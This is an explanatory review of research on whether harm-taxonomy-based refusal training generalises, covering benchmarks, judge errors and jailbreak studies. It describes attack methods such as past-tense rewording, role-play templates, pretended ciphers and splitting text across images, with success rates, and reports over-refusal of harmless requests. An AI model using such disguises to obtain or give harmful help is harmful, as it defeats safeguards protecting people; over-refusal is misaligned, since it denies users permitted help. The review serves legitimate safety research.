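# Whether safety training built on fixed definitions of harm carries over to new attacks and new settings

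## How a definition of harm is built into a model

Large language models, which run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Prediction alone doesn't teach a model to refuse requests, and the documents contain plenty of information that would help someone commit a burglary or a poisoning. Developers therefore add a later stage of safety training, in which the model learns to decline some requests. They first have to decide which ones, and most write the decision down in advance as a *harm taxonomy* (a list of categories of content or requests that a developer treats as harmful) or as a fuller *safety policy* (the written rules on what a model must refuse, may answer or should answer with care). A taxonomy is often part of the policy.

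Training examples cover only a small fraction of what users later ask. Users reword requests, look for ways around refusals, write in Zulu or Hindi, and connect models to email accounts and file systems. Requests that resemble the training examples are called *in-distribution*, and those that differ from them in kind are called *out-of-distribution*. Whether behaviour learned on in-distribution requests carries over to out-of-distribution ones is an empirical question that is hard to test.

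### Why developers fix the definition first

One public taxonomy comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) set out its twelve hazard categories in *AILuminate*, ranging from violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified medical advice. They tell human annotators to label answers strictly by the policy, whatever their own beliefs. The labels need to be consistent because they become the reference for automatic graders, and two people relying on their own intuitions will often label the same answer differently.

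A fixed list also lets outsiders check the result. MLCommons names purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers among the benchmark's users, and none of them could compare two models that had each passed a test against a private list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) argues that nobody can compare or cite verdicts based on an ad hoc taxonomy. Legal duties also encourage fixed lists. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, names risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber offence. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) maps these risks onto AILuminate hazards, so one set of results can serve both schemes. Labelling also takes less human work once a category is defined, because a model can then sort thousands of examples into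 it.

The *Distillation Recipe* classifier merges the twelve hazards into seven classes so that each has enough training examples, and it leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard is still unstable. So the categories in a list of harms partly reflect what was easy to define and collect examples of.

### From a category to a training example

In AILuminate, a request for help picking a lock belongs, if anywhere, under nonviolent crimes. The definition of that category includes property crimes "(e.g., theft, arson, and vandalism)" but doesn't mention locks. Its predecessor, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), listed theft as a subcategory and excluded acts that normally result in a municipal fine, such as littering. In either version, someone still has to decide whether lock picking counts as theft.

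Under the AILuminate definition, a response may describe nonviolent crimes or contain information about them, but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. For edge cases, Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous, to accept common knowledge that is too general to act on, and to reject an answer that assembles available facts into a plan for a crime. A general account of how pins and springs hold a lock shut would therefore be acceptable, but a timed plan for opening a neighbour's front door would not. People could reasonably disagree about how to judge an answer to a hobbyist's detailed question about one lock.

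In a later version of the standard, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. In most categories a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so an answer that condemns burglary and then explains how to do it still fails. MLCommons keeps the scoring guide and the violation rule in separate documents, so it can change the threshold without rewriting the guide.

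Developers sometimes change the threshold for what counts as harmful. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour had its models refuse any request that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, under which the response depends on whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm. The same questions about the methods car thieves use now get a broad overview because the policy labels them differently.

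*Refusal training* means training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They started from 2,483 safety examples, which earlier researchers had made by rewriting hostile prompts as instructions and having a language model write safe answers. They had a model label each example with harm categories from an existing taxonomy, then mixed between 50 and 1,000 of the examples into 20,000 ordinary ones. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the trained model's average score fell from 2.37 with no safety examples to 0.57 with 1,000 randomly chosen ones. Examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal worked better than the other kinds they tried, such as a harmful request with a safe but cooperative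 answer. With too many safety examples, though, the model started to reject harmless questions.

Another format, the preference pair, gives the model two answers to one request and marks which is better. *TRACE* (2026) includes a pair similar to the lock example. A user asks for step-by-step instructions for breaking into a car and wants to buy the tools without leaving a trail. The preferred answer is a one-sentence refusal, and the rejected answer is a numbered list of instructions.

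Neither answer names a category or gives a reason. A model could fit this pair by learning to refuse help with theft, or equally well by reacting to cars, requests for numbered steps, or the wish to stay untraceable. Thousands of other pairs narrow these possibilities, but only to the extent that the pairs vary.

### What training does with the labels

In supervised training, the developer shows the model a request *x* and the refusal *y* it should give, and adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

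L = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model currently assigns to the refusal *y* given the request *x*. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, so the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the refusal's tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. The loss is about 4.6 when the whole refusal has a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 when it has a probability of 0.9. Training repeats the adjustment over all the examples, including the ordinary ones, where *y* is a helpful answer.

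The taxonomy appears nowhere in the formula. It did its work earlier, when somebody used it to choose which requests would get a refusal.

Preference training uses the same labels as a comparison. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the model also gets evidence about what to avoid. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues give every safety-related request a category and every category a written specification. OpenAI uses the specification to produce worked answers for supervised training (a method that builds on *deliberative alignment*, training a model to reason over written safety rules before it answers) and again to score answers during reinforcement learning. The reward is a product:

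reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. To take an example with invented numbers, a model that gives a would-be burglar perfect instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal that explains itself and suggests calling a locksmith might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training will favour the last response, which is why this reward moves a model away from flat refusals. The scores also depend heavily on how the grader interprets the specification.

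### Three places a definition can sit

Safety training puts the definition into the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training sets. Changing it there takes new examples and another round of training. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Context Injection* that retraining is expensive to repeat and may not keep pace with new *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Customers who can reach the model only through a provider's interface cannot retrain it.

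Developers can also put the definition of harm in a *guard model*, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not under a safety policy. They can replace the guard without changing the main model. But many guards learn their definition from a fixed list of hazards, so developers still have to retrain a model to change it, though a smaller one.

The last option is to put the definition of harm in text that the model reads at run time. In *policy conditioning*, the developer gives the model a safety policy along with the conversation, so the definition can change without retraining. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy for a game studio that permits bloody fight scenes but forbids severed limbs. A locksmithing school could add a paragraph that allows lessons on locks. The method still depends on the model's weights, because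 the model has to follow the policy. When Zhang and colleagues used instructions and worked examples in the prompt without dedicated training, they got only modest gains.

The options combine. Xu and colleagues have a guard write a short risk report, which the main model then reads before it answers.

### Counting failures

Jailbreaks are usually measured by *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model gave harmful help. The opposite error is *over-refusal*, refusing a request that the safety policy allows. Researchers need to measure both. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) did so for 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), mostly from 2023 and 2024, and found essentially no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless requests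 and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

An attack success rate also needs a baseline. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then under eleven known attacks, and counted each answer separately with no retries. For violent crimes, harmful answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. For sexual content they fell, from 20.31% to 17.67%. The attacked rates are nearly equal, and only the baselines show that attacks produced most of one and none of the other. (The requests were not a random sample: each had already drawn an unsafe answer from at least two models in a screening round.)

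**Retries.** Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed later. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts allowed | Success rate when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The odd last row comes from a real comparison, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established rival, both on a Llama 2 model, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, fifty times each, at a setting that made its outputs very random, and got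 at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% in a similar test with a different judge.

Two models with the same failure rate on a single attempt can also behave quite differently when an attacker retries. One model might have a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while another always fails on 20% of requests and never on the rest. After fifty attempts at each request, the first model will have failed on nearly 100% of requests and the second on still only 20%. A failure rate therefore means very little without the number of attempts, and the right number to test depends on the attacker, since a patient one can try fifty times.

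**Judges.** At this scale, a language model called a *judge model* usually decides which of another model's answers count as harmful. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition of a successful attack for the judge to apply. Some studies count any answer without an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt, and some require an answer that achieves the harmful goal.

Judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how the mistakes enter the result. If the true success rate is *a*, a judge that catches a share *t* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones will report, on average,

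t·a + f·(1 − a)

In one example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's errors raise the first model's rate and lower the second's.

Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of violating answers and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. At those error rates, a model that never gave harmful help would still score 37.9%. But they measured an average of only 18.65% under attack, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of acceptable answers in the full benchmark than in the answers used to check it, perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. They warn against treating their absolute rates as precise, and this discrepancy supports that warning.

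Each retry of an attack gives the judge model another chance to raise a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge model had flagged as harmful under attack. People agreed in only 1,437 cases. Other judge models did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers, and an attack that relies on mass resampling lost most of its apparent advantage after correction for judging errors. The near-chance figure probably overstates how often judges err in ordinary use, because the selection removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The selection also excluded harmful answers that the first judge missed.

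Newer judge models still disagree. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two target models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual answers. The disagreement is mainly about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each model over-refused (r = 0.99) but much less on how often it gave harmful answers (r = 0.36).

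Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a set of 160 supposedly harmful test prompts and found that a model could answer some of them, such as a request for tips on adult dating apps, without breaking any provider's policy. Each of those answers would still count as a successful attack.

### Kinds of novelty

"Does it generalise?" covers at least seven different questions.

| What is new | What changes | The lock example |
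|---|---|---|
| Wording | The phrasing; the harm and the policy stay the same | A technical question about pins and springs |
| Attack method | Someone disguises the request in a way absent from training | The request arrives in code or inside a role-play |
| Harm | No category covers it | A flaw in an app-controlled lock, when the list covers only physical burglary |
| Language | The language of the request | The request comes in Zulu |
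| Norms | A community or country judges the act differently | Owning lock picks is a hobby in one place and an offence in another |
| Policy | The developer or customer changes the rules | A locksmithing school wants full lessons |
| Setting | The model becomes an *agent*, taking actions through tools | The agent can unlock the door itself |

These changes require different abilities. When a request comes in new wording, in a new language or through a new attack, the right response stays the same, and the model has to recognise the request in an unfamiliar form. New norms or a new policy change the right response, even though the request may be word for word the same. A model that recognises every request about lock picking and always refuses would handle paraphrases well, but it would wrongly refuse students at the locksmithing school. If no category covers a harm, the model has no label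 to apply and has to extrapolate from similar cases. An agent can also do damage through a series of steps that each look like routine office work.

Results do not transfer well even within one row. Maple and colleagues found average harmful-answer rates of 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text. The rate for encodings may be low because models failed to decode the request, in which case a more capable model could give more harmful answers. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer harmful answers under attack than to plain requests, possibly because they refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. That would be useful protection against jailbreaks, but not against harmful requests in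 ordinary prose.

Over-refusal is just as uneven. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests on one of Al Hasan and Biswas's benchmarks but 1.6% on another.

New wording looks like the mildest change in the table, but it can be enough to change whether a model refuses. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model with refusal training, two requests for the same electrical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that asked more bluntly.

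## Reworded requests: the past-tense experiment and later tests

The two pyrotechnics requests that o3 treated differently vary in vocabulary, tone and apparent purpose, so they can't show which feature changed its answer. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) made one change to 100 harmful requests, turning each into a question about how people had done the thing in the past. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, gave harmful help on 1% of the plain requests and 88% of the reworded ones, with 20 rewordings allowed for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%.

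These figures are out of date, since the paper first appeared in 2024 and newer models have replaced every one it tested. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the fault, and their attempt gives some evidence about its cause.

### The experiment

The requests come from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten harm categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a fairly weak model even then, wrote the past-tense versions. The researchers allowed up to 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any one produced a harmful answer. GPT-4 was the main judge. It compared each answer with the original request, so an answer that gave only historical information should have counted as safe.

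| Model | Plain request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, judged by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% | 51% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% | 56% |

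Each plain request was tried in one wording, while each rewritten request got 20 attempts, so retries could explain part of the gap, but not a large part. Twenty independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed about 18% of the time, and GPT-4o gave harmful help on 57% of the requests at the first rewording alone. Success rates often began to level off after about ten attempts, and 12 requests failed on GPT-4o all 20 times. If every request had carried the same 57% chance on each attempt, all 100 would have succeeded within a few attempts, so the attack must have been much less likely to work on some requests than on others. With 100 attempts per request, though, it succeeded on all 50 requests from another test set.

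The size of the effect depends a good deal on the judge. Llama 3 70B, told to count only answers that gave specific details, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 25%, less than half of GPT-4's figure. A rule-based judge that looks for stock refusal phrases put the same model at 61%. That judge also counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to plain requests as harmful, where GPT-4 counted 1%, probably because it missed refusals in unfamiliar words. Over 20 attempts, even a judge that wrongly flagged only 2% of answers would flag at least one by mistake for a third of the requests. The evidence that there is some increase is much stronger, because all three judges found one on every model.

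Success also varied by the kind of harm. On most models the rewording worked almost every time for hacking, economic harm, fraud and government decisions, and less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment or sex contain telltale words that trigger a refusal in any tense. It may also matter that such requests often ask for a finished piece of writing, such as an abusive message, while a question about how people used to abuse each other doesn't. Similarly, the researchers noticed that the rewording sometimes worked poorly on narrow tasks, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, and usually worked well when general knowledge was enough. However, each category had only about ten requests, so a single request moves a model's success rate by about ten percentage points.

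Turning a command into a question about the past changes more than the tense. It makes the request more general, and it removes the suggestion that the user is planning anything. The future-tense versions are a useful control because they are questions as well. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 61% of them, so for that model most of the rise came with either rewording and the past tense added the rest. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the future tense reached only 5%, and nearly all of the effect belonged to the past. (The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, presumably a copying slip.)

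Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the difference between the tenses. The refusal examples used in training may have included more requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

There would be some reason for a model to treat questions about the past as harmless. A museum visitor might well ask how burglars used to open locks, and the AILuminate definition allows a model to describe a crime as long as it doesn't enable one. The right response to a past-tense question is therefore often an answer that leaves out the usable details, rather than a flat refusal or full instructions.

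OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, show how this judgement can go wrong. OpenAI had trained them to reason about its usage policies before answering, yet past-tense questions succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview with GPT-4 as the judge, and on 50% for both with Llama 3 as the judge. In successful cases, the model acknowledged in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful but answered anyway, often treating it as a historical matter.

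Their answers tended to be less specific than those of the older models, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that some wouldn't count as jailbreaks under OpenAI's own published rules. Sometimes the model explained in general terms how to write an article when the attacker had wanted the article itself. OpenAI also ran separate filters on the inputs to these models, and these had much the same weakness, blocking an average of 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

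### The repair and its price

To see whether training could remove the fault, Andriushchenko and Flammarion split the 100 requests in half. They paired each of 394 past-tense versions of one half with the same one-sentence refusal. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these refusals mixed with ordinary conversations, keeping the number of refusals fixed and varying the number of conversations. They then tested it on the other half of the requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

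| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Over-refusal | Past-tense success, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 3% | 74% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 6% | 24% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 22% | 0% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 32% | 2% |
| 30% | 900 | 61% | 0% |

(The 74% appears to come from all 100 requests and the other success rates from the 50 held back for testing, where one request is worth two points.)

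When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack stopped working on the test requests, but the model refused more than a fifth of harmless requests. At 30%, it refused most of them. Every run used the same 394 refusals, so the difference between runs came from using fewer ordinary conversations as the share of refusals rose. Pham and colleagues ran into a related problem when they gave Llama 2 too many safety examples.

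The 2% mixture looks like the best compromise in the table. Llama 3 8B, the most resistant of the original eight models, had a similar past-tense success rate of 27% but refused more of the harmless requests, at 19%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the balance further, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The paper's over-refusal test also seems to miss the most obvious side effect. A model that has learned to refuse hundreds of questions about the past might start refusing ordinary history questions, such as how medieval locksmiths worked. The paper doesn't describe putting any of the harmless requests into the past tense, so the 6% figure wouldn't reflect this problem.

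### A gap in the data or in the method?

The repair supports the view that the problem was a lack of past-tense examples in the original training data. Training on rewordings of 50 requests protected the model against rewordings of 50 different ones, so what it learned carried over to new requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the failure mainly to past-tense requests being out-of-distribution.

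The need for those examples counts against the method, because refusal training is supposed to generalise from a few examples of each kind of harm. Sometimes it does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier findings that safety training in English also reduced harmful answers in other languages, although languages with little text online are a known weak spot. It's odd that refusals can carry over to another language but fail when a request is put in the past tense.

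The paper suggests that a model's internal representation of an idea is much the same across languages but has to differ between tenses. If refusal depends on those representations, it would carry over between languages but not between tenses. The paper doesn't measure the representations, so this remains a hypothesis. It also seems incomplete. A model has to keep track of which language it is reading as well as what the words mean, so the hypothesis would still need to explain why refusal training attaches to what languages share but not to what tenses share.

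The two views predict different results when a model is trained on one kind of rewording and tested on another. If training is missing only a limited set of examples, each addition should leave fewer gaps and sometimes help with forms that weren't in training. If training mostly teaches the forms it contains, the next unfamiliar form will get past the model about as often as the last one did.

Two results in the past-tense study suggest that training against one attack may not protect a model against another. R2D2 had received extra training against an attack that appends computer-optimised strings of characters to a request. It still had the highest past-tense success rate of any model, as judged by GPT-4, though it was also weak to begin with. The second result compares two OpenAI models, with Llama 3 as the judge. Strings of the same kind, built against another model, worked on 47% of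 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording worked on 47% of requests to the older model and 65% to the newer one. OpenAI's later training had evidently dealt with the familiar attack without making the model more resistant to the unfamiliar one.

Peng and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*. A language game is a rule for altering words, like the secret languages children invent. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests written in some invented games, then tested it on others. The trained model still failed to recognise harmful content in games it hadn't practised. They conclude that safety training did not carry over from one linguistic format to another.

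This makes it less likely that developers can close the gap one form at a time, because anyone can invent another rule. But altered spelling is a harsher test than a change of tense, and the experiment covers only one model, from 2024. Training on a wide mixture of disguises might give a different result.

### Same meaning, different presentation

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, propose a narrower goal than stopping every jailbreak. A model should treat the same request the same way however someone presents it. Their definition starts from a pairing M, which links each input *x* to an input *y* with the same meaning and the same degree of harm. A model is *M-link safe* if, for every pair,

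safe response to x ⟹ safe response to y

M might pair English requests with their translations, or a request made in one message with the same request spread over several. The property is a kind of consistency, and it doesn't guarantee safety on its own, because a model that gave harmful help with everything would satisfy it. It becomes useful once a model handles one form of request safely, because the model will then handle all the other forms safely too.

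Broomfield and colleagues add three practical conditions to narrow the problem. The attack should be understandable to people, work on several models, and work for many harmful goals without being redesigned for each. They mention changes of tense as an earlier example of the same weakness. Tense is an imperfect example, though, because a question about history may be less harmful than the original request.

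Their own tests keep the words the same and change only how the model receives them. One set contains 500 harmful requests in 13 forms, including plain text, a picture of the text, and the text divided among several pictures. These are the average success rates over three runs for the simplest English versions, on models from 2024:

| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
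| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

The judge counted any engagement with the harmful aim as a success, so the absolute rates may overstate how often the attacks succeeded. Still, the differences between forms are large, and which form works best varies by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more vulnerable when the text was divided among several images than when it was in a single image, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was less vulnerable. A developer who had tested only text would have rated Gemini 1.5 Flash safer than GPT-4o.

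Average success rates can also be similar for two formats even when many attacks work in only one of them. A larger set presents each of 4,136 harmful requests both as one message and as several. The requests also ask for the answer in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil. Across models, 21.0% of the single-message attacks and 24.1% of the divided ones succeeded. On Claude 3 Opus, however, half of the successful attacks worked in only one format, with 41.7% working only when divided and 8.3% only as a single message.

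Some models may have had low success rates because they failed to read the request, not because they recognised the harm, as with the encoded requests in Maple and colleagues' tests. Models understood fewer than 3% of the instructions when the pictures contained Welsh or Tamil, compared with about 45% for the same languages in text.

Other models may look safe because they refuse unusual formats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests presented in unusual visual formats. Broomfield and colleagues suspect that safety training contains many examples of ciphers and similar tricks while ordinary training contains few, which would teach a model to associate the format with harm.

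They also built a defence that changes the input rather than the chat model's training. A model first rewrites the user's input as a plain English instruction, and the chat model answers that version. If the chat model refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, it answers the original input. This is meant to turn unfamiliar inputs into a form that safety training covered well.

Broomfield and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o with the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against it. The attacks' success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests in the same formats rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used tool from Nvidia, cut the success rate to 7% but refused 42% of the harmless requests. The rewriting method needs up to three model calls for one answer, plus a check on whether the trial answer was a refusal. The harmless test set had only 90 requests.

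Rewriting works best when only the presentation of a request has changed. Given a past-tense question, the rewriting model would have to decide whether the user wants history or instructions. If it kept the past tense, the chat model might answer as before, but if it turned the question into a request for instructions, it would misrepresent users who only wanted history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest checking the chat model's output instead, since usable instructions look much the same whatever tense the question was in. That seems more promising for this weakness, though it depends on a judge that can tell instructions from history.

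### Newer models

Rewording harmful requests in the past tense still works. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested one reworded version of each of 100 harmful requests and recorded success rates of 45% on GPT-5, 61% on o3 and about 57% on average across eleven models, mostly from 2025. The scoring was lenient, because the judge was given only the answer and counted it as a success if it contained information that someone could plausibly misuse. Some of the successes may therefore be harmless historical accounts.

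The wider gap between plain and altered requests also persists in at least one current model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports a test by the research organisation FAR.AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under one fixed attack.

Other developers have done much better. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI had tested four leading models that July, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack it ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The ranking covers a model's safeguards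 as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of refusal training from that of filters around the model.

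## Refusal training tested on attacks it never saw

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested refusal training without any filters in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. They started with 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) that had no safety training. They trained copies of each on the same harmful requests, teaching some to refuse plainly and others to reason about a request before refusing it. They then tried attacks that no copy had met in training.

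### Same requests, different answers

Wang and colleagues built two training sets. The small one has 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, and the large one has 5,000 and 30,000. GPT-4o wrote the answers. For the reasoning version, the researchers put a page of guidelines in front of each harmful request, instructing GPT-4o to work in steps, criticise its own reasoning, score the safety of what it had written from 0 to 1, and use the scores in its final answer. They used two other models to help discard examples that didn't follow the guidelines or didn't refuse. They then removed the guidelines, so the trained model had to produce the reasoning without them. The guidelines describe how to think about a request and don't list kinds of harm, whereas deliberative alignment uses written rules for each category of harm.

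Adding a stretch of reasoning *T* before the refusal *y* changes the training loss from −log p(y | x) to

−log p(T, y | x) = −log p(T | x) − log p(y | x, T)

A plain refusal is nearly the same for every harmful request, so a model can predict it from any cue those requests share. Reasoning about a request changes with the request, so to predict it the model has to track what the user is asking for.

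The tests included direct requests and four kinds of disguise: popular role-play templates, a pretence that the conversation is in cipher, past-tense questions, and persuasive stories about why the user needs the information. Each request got one attempt, with the model always choosing its likeliest next token. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, was the judge. These are the attack success rates after training on the large set:

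| Test | Requests | 8B, plain refusals | 8B, guided reasoning | 70B, plain refusals | 70B, guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 200 | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play templates | 200 | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Pretended cipher | 200 | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 100 | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 50 | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Guided reasoning cut the average attack success rate across the four disguises from 61% to 16% on the 8B model and from 69% to 15% on the 70B model. Tests of direct requests alone would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

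The plain-refusal figures come from a very simple training method, though. Meta's chat version of the earlier Llama 3 8B, which went through much more elaborate training, failed on 2% of the role-play templates and 32% of the persuasive requests, so the 92% is a poor guide to how products of the time performed. Llama Guard 3 helped choose the reasoning examples and later judged the results. This could make the reasoning version look better than it was, but probably not by much, since plain refusals are easy to recognise.

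A later comparison with other data found a smaller benefit. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models on 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones, with or without reasoning. They also trained a version on preference pairs. One of their tests uses 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a collection modelled on what real users try:

| Model | No safety training | Plain refusals | Reasoning, then answer | Preference pairs |
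|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

Reasoning made little difference on Llama and none on Qwen3, a 2025 model. It helped much more on a smaller test of direct requests and six well-known disguises, where the attack success rate against Llama fell from 34.3% to 6.7%. So the benefit of reasoning depends heavily on which unseen attacks the researchers choose. Preference training did best on WildJailbreak, perhaps because the rejected answers gave the model examples of what to avoid. However, that version used a different set of 11,179 training pairs, which may account for part of its advantage.

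### More refusals, mixed results

If refusal training fails because it has too few examples, a larger set should help. Wang and colleagues' results with plain refusals support this for some attacks and not for others:

| Test | 8B, small set | 8B, large set | 70B, small set | 70B, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Role-play templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55% | 70% |
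| Pretended cipher | 50% | 58% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 66% | 50% | 69% | 40% |
| Persuasion | 84% | 92% | 86% | 72% |

After more training, past-tense questions worked less often, while role-play templates worked more often on both models, by 28 and 30 requests out of 200. Persuasion worked more often on the 8B model, but by only four requests out of 50. The cipher attack also became more successful on all three other models the researchers trained, from Google, Mistral and Alibaba. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, its success rate rose from 56% to 87.5%.

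The larger set contains about six times as many harmful requests as the smaller one but twelve times as many ordinary ones, so the harmful share falls from 24% to 14%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that extra ordinary conversations weakened a repair for past-tense attacks. The ordinary examples may also have made these models better at following long instructions, which role-play templates rely on. A test that added refusals while keeping the ordinary examples fixed could distinguish between these explanations.

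With guided reasoning, training on the large set protected at least as well as training on the small one against every attack. The success rate of the persuasion attack fell from 72% to 44% on the 8B model, and that of the cipher attack fell from 18.5% to 0% on the 70B model.

### A bound on the error

Wang and colleagues explain the gap between direct and disguised requests with an inequality from *domain adaptation*, the study of models that train on one kind of data and then have to work on another:

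ε_test(M) ≤ ε_train(M) + d_M(p_train, p_test) + λ

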